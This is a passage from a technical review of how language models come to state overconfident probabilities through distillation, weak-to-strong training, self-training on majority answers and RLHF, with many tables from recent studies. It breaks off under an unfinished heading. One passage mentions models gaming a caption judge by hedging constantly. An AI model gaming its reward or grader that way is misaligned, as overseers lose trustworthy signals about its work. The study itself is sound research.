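One of Medina and colleagues' experiments comes close to weak supervision. On ImageNet, a larger image dataset, their ConvNeXt-Tiny teacher was right 65.9% of the time, while the student reached 70.1% when trained on true labels alone. After distillation, the student was right 69.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 3.6 points higher than the teacher's, but its confidence was 5.4 points higher, so its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 6.2 points, compared with 4.4 for the teacher. The student's ECE was also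 higher, at 0.194 compared with the teacher's 0.152.

That is amplification from a weaker teacher, but it is only one result, and true labels had a weight of 0.2 in the loss. The ImageNet figures also contain an error, because the student trained without a teacher is listed with an ECE of 0.127 and a gap of 0.159, and an ECE can never be smaller than the gap.

A stronger student often starts with good probabilities of its own, and training it to match the teacher's can overwrite them. Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, distilled a language model with 7 billion parameters into one with 3 billion. They found that the teacher's labels helped much less where the teacher was uncertain, even though the student had often been more certain than the teacher in those cases. They point out that both common versions of the KL loss are lowest when the student's probabilities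 equal the teacher's. Training therefore pulls the student's confidence towards the teacher's, whether or not the teacher's confidence is justified.

Nothing in the loss prevents the student from copying the teacher's overconfidence. The student's loss approaches the teacher's as the student and its training set grow, according to a formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their experiments. Yao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not yet studied calibration closely enough in weak-to-strong training.

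In a hypothetical case, a supervisor is right 70% of the time with a mean confidence of 90%, and a stronger student starts out right 80% of the time with a confidence of 80%. If training raises the student's confidence to 90% without changing its answers, the student becomes overconfident by 10 points, half as much as the supervisor. If the student also learns to copy the supervisor's answers, its accuracy falls to 70% and its overconfidence reaches 20 points.

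## Do language models copy the confidence stated in their training text?

Language models copy the confidence stated in their training text, at least when they can predict it from the question and the reasoning. The best evidence is *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained students on one model's answers and varied the source of the confidence numbers. The teacher and students were the same size, so the study did not test weak-to-strong training. In a second study, a student far smaller than its teacher did not reproduce the teacher's way of expressing confidence.

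### One model's answers, four sources of confidence

The teacher was Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. Xi and colleagues gave it 15,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, and sampled 20 replies to each. Every reply ended with an answer and a confidence score from 1 to 100. They then prepared training text with confidence numbers from four sources:

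- the teacher's own stated score
- answer frequency, the share of the teacher's replies to a question that gave the same answer
- measured accuracy, the share of its replies to that question that were right
- a probe's estimate that the answer was right

The probe is a logistic regression on the teacher's hidden state just before it writes the answer. If h is that hidden state, the estimate is

p = σ(w·h + b)

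where σ turns any number into a probability, and the weights w and the constant b come from fitting the probe to about 10,000 answers marked right or wrong. Measured accuracy and the probe therefore both need true labels, while the other two sources don't.

On new TriviaQA questions, the probe had an ECE of 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the teacher's stated confidence. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found a similar advantage for probes in five open models, including a version of Qwen3-14B. After the models had answered, probes had a lower ECE than stated confidence by 0.17 on factual questions and 0.18 on logic, but by only 0.06 on mathematics. The TriviaQA probe did not stay calibrated on a harder set of competition mathematics problems, 94% of which Qwen3-14B got right. The probe's ECE there was 0.398, although it still separated right answers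 from wrong ones well.

Xi and colleagues relabeled a reply by replacing the final score and any confidence number in the reasoning, but they kept the answer even if it was wrong. When asked for the first UK city to be European City of Culture, in 1990, the teacher answered York with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe gave York 0.665, so the training text kept York as the answer but changed the confidence to 66 in both the reasoning and the final score.

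A new number can clash with the words around it, as when "definitely true" appears beside a confidence of 35. Xi and colleagues therefore added a coherence filter. They discarded replies whose reasoning contained several confidence numbers or one that contradicted the final score. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the wording fitted the new number. For each question, they started with the reply whose probe score was closest to the question's average and kept the first reply rated 5. The filter didn't check whether answers were right.

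The students started from the base version of Qwen3-14B, which had been pretrained but not taught to reason in this way. Each was trained on 10,000 of these replies.

### Each student followed its source

Xi and colleagues tested the students on TriviaQA and on three other sets of factual questions not used in training. The other sets were harder. The teacher answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and averaged 26% on the others.

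| Source of the confidence numbers | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on the other three sets | AUROC on the other three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining (the teacher itself) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Teacher's own scores | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Answer frequency | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Measured accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe, averaged over all replies to the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

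All five students were right about 75% of the time on TriviaQA and 28% on the other three sets, so the large differences in ECE come from the confidence they stated. Training gave the final score three times the usual weight for most of the students, but not for the one in the second row. The extra weight mattered little, since the probe-trained student still had an ECE of 0.129 on those three sets when trained without it.

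The next table sorts the TriviaQA questions into tenths by the teacher's stated confidence. The bottom row is the average over all ten groups.

| Teacher's stated confidence | Teacher's accuracy | Probe | Student of teacher's scores | Student of answer frequency | Student of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.675 (lowest tenth) | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.756 | 0.374 | 0.295 |
| 0.803 | 0.331 | 0.337 | 0.817 | 0.522 | 0.424 |
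| 0.907 (fourth tenth) | 0.546 | 0.601 | 0.906 | 0.752 | 0.645 |
| 0.989 (highest tenth) | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.972 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| 0.903 (average) | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.906 | 0.797 | 0.757 |

The student that learned from the teacher's own scores inherited the teacher's overconfidence. It had almost exactly the same mean confidence as the teacher, and its overconfidence gap was about +0.16, compared with roughly +0.18 for the teacher. The gap was slightly smaller because the student got more answers right. The student that learned from the probe had a gap of about +0.01.

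In the lowest tenth, the first student was more confident than its teacher (0.756 versus 0.675). Chance may explain part of this gap, because this group contains the questions on which the teacher's scores were unusually low, and a student can't copy chance variation. In the highest tenth, the student was slightly less confident than the teacher. Their average confidence over all questions was the same, so the student gave less extreme scores than the teacher but was no more overconfident overall.

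The student trained on the probe's labels learned most of the correction but not all of it. In the lowest tenth, it stated a confidence of 0.295 where the probe gave 0.191. An 8-billion-parameter Ministral model gave similar results. Its ECE on the three unfamiliar sets fell from 0.634 to 0.140 with the probe's labels and to 0.089 with the averaged labels.

The student did not copy every error in the answer frequency. On 13% of the TriviaQA questions, the probe's estimate was far higher than the answer frequency, which was 0.38 below the teacher's accuracy. Xi and colleagues' detailed results show that the student was slightly overconfident on those questions, by 0.04, which contradicts their statement that it inherited the error. The student apparently couldn't predict when the answer frequency would be misleadingly low, so it didn't learn to be underconfident there.

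### Why measured accuracy was a worse target than the probe

On unfamiliar questions, the student trained on measured accuracy had twice the ECE of the student trained on the probe's labels. Measured accuracy should in theory be the ideal training target, because a calibrated model's confidence should equal its accuracy, and it was also the more accurate label. Xi and colleagues calculated both labels from ten replies per question and compared them with the teacher's accuracy on ten more. After allowing for sampling noise, the typical error was 0.077 for measured accuracy and 0.187 for the probe.

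The two kinds of label differ in how they rank the replies and in how extreme their values are. To find out which difference mattered, Xi and colleagues trained on two hybrid sets of labels. Suppose three replies have accuracy labels of 0, 50 and 100 and probe labels of 20, 90 and 60. One hybrid combines the accuracy ranking with the probe's values, giving 20, 60 and 90. The other combines the probe's ranking with the accuracy values, giving 0, 100 and 50.

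| Ranking | Values | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on the other three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 |
| Accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 |
| Probe | Accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 |

The probe's milder values helped only on the kind of question used in training. Its ranking accounted for about 70% of the improvement on unfamiliar questions. Nearly all of the ranking's contribution came from questions the students almost never got right. On those questions, the student trained on measured accuracy still stated an average confidence of 0.29, compared with 0.18 for the student trained on the hybrid with the probe's ranking.

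Xi and colleagues suggest that a student can learn the probe's labels more easily than measured accuracy. The probe's estimate depends only on the teacher's hidden state, and a student from the same family probably represents the question similarly. Measured accuracy also reflects differences between questions that the hidden state doesn't capture. The student can memorise those differences for the training questions, but this doesn't help it with new ones. Consistent with this explanation, students fitted the labels with the probe's ranking more closely, even on training questions. They caution that this evidence doesn't prove the explanation, and they ran the hybrids only on Qwen.

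The way a language model learns written numbers may add to the problem. Suppose two questions look equally unfamiliar to the student, but the teacher always gets one right and the other wrong, so their accuracy labels are 100 and 1. On similar new questions, the student would learn to write 100 half the time and 1 the other half. Its average confidence would be about right, but its ECE would be about 0.5, because answers marked 100 and answers marked 1 would each be right half the time. If the labels came from a probe that gave both questions 50, the student would learn to write 50. Stated numbers are like hard labels in this respect, because the student learns how often each number appears but a reader sees only one of them.

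Some evidence supports this. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the student trained on measured accuracy gave much more variable scores when asked the same question repeatedly, with a standard deviation of 0.198 compared with 0.088 for the student trained on the probe's output.

A smaller experiment in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) gave a more extreme result. Cacioli labelled 2,000 trivia questions by how many of ten answers from Gemma 3 4B were right, then trained the same model to state a matching confidence. About 85% of the questions had either ten right answers or none. The trained model stated only 5% or 95%, almost equally often. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% when it stated 95%. These errors nearly cancelled out, so its overconfidence gap was close to zero, but its ECE was about 0.18.

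Cacioli also tried two other sets of labels. One left out every question on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so nearly all the remaining labels were high. The model then stated near-maximum confidence 98% of the time, and its AUROC was 0.509, no better than chance. In a control, Cacioli shuffled the full set of labels among the questions. The model fitted the shuffled labels just as well in training, but its AUROC on new questions was 0.501. The labels evidently need to include low confidence as well as high, and the low labels need to be on questions that the student can recognise as hard. The successful version was not part of Cacioli's original plan, and it lowered the model's accuracy from 57% to 50%.

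### Confident misconceptions

None of these training targets fixed confident misconceptions, which are wrong answers that a model gives consistently. To look for them, Xi and colleagues retrained the students on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and asked each test question with its options in four different orders. The table gives the mean confidence for three groups of questions.

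| Source of confidence | Same right answer in every order | Answer changes with the order | Same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's stated score | 0.938 | 0.848 | 0.889 |
| Probe | 0.909 | 0.573 | 0.674 |
| Student of measured accuracy | 0.922 | 0.514 | 0.652 |
| Student of probe | 0.908 | 0.622 | 0.694 |

In the last column, the models were right only 4% to 7% of the time. The retrained students were less confident in their misconceptions than the teacher was. But they were still more confident in them than in answers that changed with the order of the options, which were right over 40% of the time. Someone who checked the students' least confident answers first would therefore check the order-dependent answers before the misconceptions, even though the misconceptions were more likely to be wrong.

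It's surprising that measured accuracy didn't help more, because it gives a consistently wrong answer a label near zero. The likely reason is that the student can't distinguish these questions from the ones it answers correctly. If the answers to 95 of 100 familiar-looking questions are right and the other five are misconceptions, the student does best by stating 95% for all of them. It is then calibrated over the whole group but badly overconfident on the five. The probe has the same weakness, with a mean estimate of 0.71 on the training questions that the teacher never got right.

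Using answer frequency as the measure of confidence makes the problem worse, because a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer gets a high score. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 TriviaQA questions and then sampled three more answers to each. For four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer. A student trained on those frequencies would be given these wrong answers with complete confidence. The sample is small, but it suggests that misconceptions also occur on open-ended questions.

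### A student that did not match its teacher

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied the words that models use while reasoning. They asked whether a model sounds as sure as it is internally, which is a different question from whether it is right. For each step of the reasoning, a judge model rated how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1, and the token probabilities gave an internal confidence on the same scale. The match for that step is

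match = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Gani and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student that had learned from its reasoning. On both Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, two sets of very hard questions, the student was less accurate than its teacher but sounded more decisive and had higher internal confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, the student was right 6% of the time, and its mean decisiveness was 0.68.

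The overall match was 0.736 for the teacher and 0.785 for the student on Humanity's Last Exam, and 0.769 and 0.766 on SuperGPQA. The teacher was cautious in both its wording and its probabilities, while the student was bolder in both, so models with a similar match can still behave differently.

Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about mathematics and science. The fine-tuned models questioned and corrected themselves more, but their internal confidence fell much less than their decisiveness, or not at all. On SuperGPQA, Llama 3.1 8B's decisiveness fell from 0.804 to 0.463, while its internal confidence rose from 0.739 to 0.787. Qwen2.5 7B's decisiveness fell from 0.959 to 0.584, and its internal confidence fell from 0.909 to 0.822.

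Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, suggest that a model may learn some of its confident language from text unrelated to the question. For each answer, they found ten training documents that resembled the question and answer and ten that resembled the request for a confidence score, then estimated which had more influence on the stated number. The documents about the question had more influence in only about 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B, and about 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B. They estimated influence by comparing gradients rather than by retraining the models without those documents, so the results are only suggestive.

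### What separates the two cases

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Xi and colleagues compared the number a student wrote with the number in its training text. Gani and colleagues compared a student's wording with its own internal confidence. Training text contains the teacher's wording but not its token probabilities, so a student could copy every hedge and its wording could still match its own internal confidence less well than the teacher's wording matched the teacher's.

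That doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1's student also sounded more decisive than its teacher. The student's size may matter. A teacher expresses doubt where it lacks knowledge, and a much smaller model from another family has different gaps, so it may be unable to identify which questions call for doubt. Xi and colleagues' students came from the teacher's own family and had the same number of parameters, which probably made the teacher's confidence easier to predict. The format was also easier to learn because they only had to give one number in a fixed place after a short factual question, whereas DeepSeek-R1's expressions of doubt are spread over thousands of words.

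Xi and colleagues' result is also better controlled. They changed the confidence numbers and kept the rest of the training nearly the same, while Gani and colleagues compared finished models that differed in many ways and ran DeepSeek-R1 in a compressed form. Their comparison of teacher and student also relies on one measure of internal confidence. Across all their tests, decisiveness correlated at 0.631 with the measure based on token probabilities, but at only 0.104 with one based on resampling the reasoning.

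Neither experiment tested a student stronger than its teacher. A direct test would train a larger model on a smaller one's answers, changing only the stated confidence, as Xi and colleagues did. As with soft labels, the larger model could end up less overconfident than its teacher just by getting more answers right. But it might also be able to detect the smaller model's mistakes, and training on the smaller model's confidence scores would then teach it to state high confidence in answers it could have identified as wrong.

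## When does a student end up more overconfident than its supervisor?

A student can become more overconfident than its supervisor when its training labels omit the supervisor's uncertainty, when it repeatedly trains on its own answers, or when the supervisor has information that the student won't have when it is used. This can happen even when the supervisor is perfectly calibrated.

### How a top answer hides doubt

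Suppose a supervisor gives "true" a probability of 0.7 on every question of a certain kind, and "true" is the right answer to 70% of them. The supervisor is calibrated on these questions, but if it labels each one with its top answer, every label is "true". The student learns to answer "true" with 100% confidence, but it is right only 70% of the time.

The supervisor could instead draw each label at random from its own probabilities, so that 70% of the labels are "true" and 30% are "false". With enough examples, the student then learns a probability of 0.7.

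| Labels | Share of labels that are right | Student's confidence | Student's accuracy | Overconfidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's top answer | 70% | 100% | 70% | +30 |
| Answer sampled from the supervisor's probabilities | 58% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The sampled labels are less accurate (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), but they produce the better-calibrated student because their proportions preserve the supervisor's uncertainty. A student that memorises each sampled label will still give it a probability near 1. A soft label of 0.7 avoids this because it includes the uncertainty in every example. Busbridge and colleagues saw the difference in language models, where students trained only on a well-calibrated teacher's most likely token became overconfident.

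Labels also lose information about doubt when developers collect several human labels for each example and keep only the majority's. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) models this with people who label each example independently. A classifier that learns from all the labels recovers the probability that a person says "true". One that learns from the majority vote tends to give the same answers with more confidence, because it learns how often the majority says "true". If each person says "true" with a probability of 0.7, the majority of three people says it 78% of the time, and the majority of nine says it 90% of the time.

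For normally distributed inputs and many labellers, the classifier's log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), grow in proportion to the square root of the number of labellers. Quadrupling the number of labellers therefore roughly doubles the log-odds, which would raise a confidence of 0.70 to 0.84. On two real image datasets and one partly synthetic one, classifiers trained on majority votes were miscalibrated, and those trained on all the labels were better calibrated.

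Whether the extra confidence is a fault depends on why people disagree. If a question has a clear answer and people sometimes make mistakes, the majority is more likely to be right. If they disagree because the evidence is ambiguous, as it can be when doctors judge a skin lesion from a photograph, a vote doesn't remove the ambiguity. One advantage of majority votes, which Cheng and colleagues prove, is that they keep improving accuracy as labellers are added, even when the classifier's assumptions about the labellers are wrong.

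### Repeated training on a model's own answers

Researchers worried about models learning from their own outputs well before they trained language models this way. In pseudo-labelling, an image classifier learns from a few correctly labelled pictures, labels many more itself and trains on those labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that a classifier trained with a simple version of this method overfits its own wrong labels, which they call confirmation bias. Using mixup and keeping a minimum number of correctly labelled pictures in each training batch both reduced the problem. The first pseudo-labels seem to matter most. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that their accuracy affects how strong the bias becomes, and that extra pseudo-labels help more when researchers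 add them early.

Repetition doesn't have to raise confidence, though. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.7 and trains on answers sampled from its own probabilities, about 70% of its labels are "true". Cross-entropy training pulls the model towards that share, so on average its probability stays at 0.7. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, give the general result that the average gradient is zero when a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution.

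Two common practices upset this balance. Developers often use top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens. With a top-p of 0.95, a token with a probability of 0.96 is always chosen, just as it would be if the model always took its most likely token. Developers also tend to train on the same answers more than once, which pulls the model towards whichever answers happened to be sampled.

Sumit and colleagues measured both effects in Qwen3-1.7B. In each of five rounds, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers. On a test of 600 multiple-choice questions, the original model was 96.3% confident on average and 57.3% accurate. Its confidence had little room to rise, so they rescaled its probabilities until it was roughly calibrated and applied the same rescaling after the last round.

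| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round | Overconfidence gap after five rounds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p sampling, two passes | 79.5% | +4.9 |
| Exact sampling, two passes* | 85.6% | +2.6 |
| Top-p sampling, one pass | 94.4% | −1.7 |
| Exact sampling, one pass* | 100.3% | −7.3 |
| Top-p sampling, two passes over a random half of the answers | 88.1% | −0.3 |
| Top-p sampling, two passes over the most confident half* | 83.0% | +4.6 |

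*One run; the other rows average three.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token as it writes its answers. With top-p sampling and two passes, it fell by 60% over four rounds. Accuracy and AUROC hardly changed, with accuracy at 56.7% after five rounds. But among the fifth of answers in which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, so someone who relied only on those answers would see about 50% more mistakes.

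With exact sampling and a single pass, entropy stayed level, as expected from the zero-gradient argument. The model still became underconfident on the multiple-choice questions, so stable uncertainty in one kind of answer doesn't guarantee stable calibration in another. Training on only its most confident answers made the model overconfident. That result comes from one run, but it suggests that filtering training data by confidence could make other models overconfident too.

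In *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of self-improvement, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two Llama-based models criticise and revise their own answers for several rounds, and report that ECE tended to rise. The models' weights stayed the same between rounds, so this is evidence about self-revision and not about what a student learns from labels.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's initial preference for an answer more directly. The model generates several answers to each question, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When developers don't know the right answer, they can reward the one the model gives most often.

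Let p be the probability of that majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that a complete update would change p to

p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the majority answer's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.80 after one update, 0.92 after two and 0.97 after three. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If the majority answer is right on 60% of such questions, the model starts out calibrated and ends up overconfident by 37 points, without changing any of its top answers. Each step of real training makes only part of this update, but the probability still approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and every step makes it more likely, which are the assumptions of He and colleagues' proof.

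A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on mathematics problems at first did as well on competition problems as a model trained on the true answers, or better. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The reward depends on how often the model's answers agree with each other, so it is also a rough measure of confidence, and the model was becoming more confident as it became less accurate. Tuning the training only delayed this, and even with the most stable settings, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

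The researchers also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding certainty instead of agreement. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's first preference, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Wrong labels seem to drive the collapse. In experiments from *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of the majority labels fell steadily before the model's performance dropped sharply, and training remained stable when the researchers masked only the wrong labels.

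Collecting more votes doesn't help on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. A single answer is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of 15 is wrong 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this kind of error from the chance variation in small votes. More votes remove that variation, but developers generally can't detect a wrong majority without outside supervision, because it looks just as decisive as a right one.

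*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that an algorithm that avoids collapse with few problems can collapse with many, and that the risk is greater when the model starts out uncertain. Models that started out confident never collapsed, but one that started out confidently wrong could avoid collapse and stay overconfident. This is a concern for weak-to-strong training because if a student learns its supervisor's predictable errors and then trains on its own majority answers, those errors are among the first preferences that the later training will strengthen.

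### A teacher that has seen the solution

A student can become overconfident by learning a level of confidence that is justified only for its teacher. Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of problems by itself and 95% when its prompt includes a worked solution. With the solution, it states a confidence of 0.95 and is calibrated. If a student learns to state 0.95 along with the reasoning, and its accuracy rises to 70%, it is overconfident by 25 points.

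*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes an answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains help, such as a correct solution. After each answer, the model writes its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and the student learns to match the teacher on that number too.

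Let x be the question and z the help. Let μ(x) be the student's chance of being right and μ_T(x, z) the teacher's. The theory has three propositions:

1. The student can't work out the teacher's chance of being right. If z contains information about success that x doesn't, μ_T differs between cases that look the same to the student. The student's best prediction, measured by squared error, is the average of μ_T over those cases, which Zhang and colleagues equate with μ(x).
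2. Help makes the teacher's answers less varied. The uncertainty that remains when x and z are both known equals the uncertainty given x alone, minus the information that z adds. Matching the teacher then pushes the student to concentrate its probabilities as well.
3. Developers choose help that works. The teacher's average chance of being right is therefore higher than the student's, so the teacher's confidence is too high a target for the student.

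Most of the argument depends on the proposition about helpful contexts, which does little more than restate its assumption that the help works. It also conflicts with part of the first proposition. The average of μ_T equals μ(x) only if z is evidence about an answer whose chance of being right is already fixed. If z helps the teacher find the answer, the average is higher than μ(x), and even a student that predicts this average perfectly will be overconfident.

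The entropy result also has a gap. It compares the teacher with the average of the teacher's own answers over all possible help, but the student's answers without help may be distributed differently. It is plausible that training must make the student more certain, but the result doesn't prove it.

Independent evidence suggests that a teacher expresses less doubt when it is given the solution. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong. When they added a full solution to the prompt, its accuracy rose from 30% to 98%, and its use of words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" fell from 182.5 per answer to 8.8. This was partly because the answers were much shorter, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell, from about 14 to 5.

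They then fine-tuned the same model separately on 800 correct answers of each kind. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 54.8% before this training, 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, and 20.2% after training on the answers written with the solution. They suggest that the student learned to write as if it had the solution, and so lost the habit of questioning its own steps. They counted words and correct answers but did not measure calibration error.

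### Did the overconfidence gap grow?

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on tool use, where the model must choose the right software command for a request. They trained the models in two ways. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher receives a reference answer from the dataset. In self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), it receives one of the model's own successful attempts. The table gives mean stated confidence, with the overconfidence gap in points in brackets.

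| Model and task | Before training | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 89.7% (+58.7) | 97.2% (+48.1) | 93.5% (+12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1% (+32.4) | 99.6% (+32.0) | 97.3% (+31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.1% (+49.3) | 88.2% (+43.0) | 94.9% (+31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1% (+36.7) | 98.1% (+30.5) | 98.5% (+30.5) |

Distillation narrowed the overconfidence gap in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, although they write that it widened the gap. Mean confidence rose each time, but accuracy rose by more. On chemistry, SDFT raised Qwen3-8B's confidence by 7.5 points and its accuracy by 18.1, from 31.0% to 49.1%. With SDPO, its accuracy reached 80.6%.

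In one case, the student's confidence became almost useless for finding mistakes. Zhang and colleagues measured discrimination with a stricter version of AUROC that gives no credit for ties. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, SDFT reduced this score from 0.396 to 0.085. Nearly all the model's answers had a confidence close to 1, so most pairs of correct and incorrect answers were probably tied. Even with the half credit that ordinary AUROC gives for ties, the score could not have been above 0.54. This drop was not typical, since the stricter score rose in six of the eight comparisons.

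The gap did grow where training failed to raise accuracy enough. Models trained with SDFT on one task and tested on the other had a larger gap than the original model in all four cases. In three of them the increase was less than one point, which is too small to mean much. For Olmo-3-7B, trained on tool use and tested on chemistry, the gap rose from 49.3 to 57.4 points. In another test, Qwen3-8B was trained on both tasks in turn. Its accuracy on tool use ended at 64.7%, the same as before any training, while its confidence rose from 97.1% to 99.9%.

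These results support amplification relative to the teacher, but not relative to the same model before training. Training made the student more confident but less overconfident on the task it had practised. The student was probably still much more overconfident than its teacher, because a teacher that can read the solution is nearly always right, so its high confidence is justified. Zhang and colleagues don't report the teacher's gap, so the comparison with the teacher relies on results such as the 98% accuracy that Kim and colleagues measured.

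Most of the student's gap was also there before distillation, so the teacher didn't create it. But if the teacher states a confidence near 1, the student can close the gap only by getting more answers right. That worked in chemistry. In mathematics, Kim and colleagues found that SDPO with full solutions lowered a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME by about 40%. If the model's stated confidence rose as it did in the chemistry tests, its gap must have widened, but they didn't measure stated confidence.

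Zhang and colleagues also propose a "scaling law of miscalibration", under which more capable models stay overconfident. After SDFT, Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all stated confidence close to 100%. But the 12 larger models they tested on the chemistry questions varied in calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 71.9% of the time with a mean confidence of 99.7%, whereas Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy and mean confidence were both 83.8%, with an ECE of 0.027. GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. Greater capability evidently doesn't remove overconfidence by itself, though capable models can be well calibrated.

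### Training on the student's own success rate

The proposed fix, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's help for the reasoning and replaces only the confidence:

1. The student answers each question several times without help, normally eight.
2. A checker marks the answers. If six of the eight are right, the confidence target is 0.75.
3. The software writes this number over the confidence in the student's answer and in the teacher's prompt.
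4. The student trains on the revised answer in the usual way.

The software recalculates the success rate during training, so the target rises as the student improves. The number of attempts matters because a single attempt can only give a target of 0 or 1. The student stayed overconfident with four or fewer attempts, and using more than eight brought little further gain.

CaOPD lowered ECE in all eight combinations of model, task and training method, and accuracy either rose or fell by less than half a point. The gains varied widely. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry with SDPO, ECE fell only from 0.157 to 0.141. On tool use with SDFT, the overconfidence gap went from +32.0 points to −0.7, but ECE was still 0.228, so large errors in both directions were cancelling out. The measure of discrimination recovered from 0.085 to 0.555.

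The student's improved calibration did not transfer reliably to new tasks. After CaOPD training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B was still 30.7 points overconfident on tool use, compared with 32.4 before training. After training on tool use, it was 10.9 points underconfident on chemistry. Xi and colleagues, who also trained students on measured accuracy, found a similar weakness on unfamiliar questions.

The method also needs a way to check answers. Where none exists, Zhang and colleagues suggest counting how often the student's answers match those of the teacher, which is given the solution. Using these matches instead of checked answers raised Qwen3-8B's ECE only slightly, from 0.266 to 0.271 on chemistry and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tool use. This works because that teacher is usually right. If the teacher were a weak supervisor whose mistakes the student had copied, their answers would match every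 time on those mistakes, and the student would be trained to give them a confidence of 1.

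## Do human raters and reward models teach overconfidence?

Human raters and reward models probably teach some overconfidence, mainly by penalising expressions of doubt. Raters choose hedged answers slightly less often than unhedged ones, reward models score hedged answers much lower, and models tend to state higher confidence after training on those scores. But no experiment has yet traced one group of raters' preferences through to a trained model's calibration. Training that rewards only correct answers can also produce overconfidence, without any raters.

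### From a rater's choice to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model to give the chosen answer a higher score. If R is the score, the usual loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where σ turns any number into a probability. This is cross-entropy with a hard label, so with unlimited data the difference in scores equals the log-odds of the raters' choice. If raters choose plain answers over hedged ones 60% of the time, the reward model should score plain answers higher by log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41.

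Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its earlier version. As with the majority-answer rewards in the previous section, a complete update multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(difference in reward ÷ β). If a model hedges half the time before this training, it ends up hedging 40% of the time with β = 1, which matches the raters' choices, and less than 2% of the time with β = 0.1. A mild preference against hedging can therefore almost eliminate it, even if the reward model reproduces the raters' preference exactly.

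Developers can also penalise doubt on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to caption images. Each hedge, such as "possibly" or "appears", beyond a free allowance cuts the caption's reward by about 10%, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. The penalty is meant to stop models from gaming the judge by hedging constantly, but it applies equally whether or not the doubt is justified.

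### Raters who miss confident mistakes

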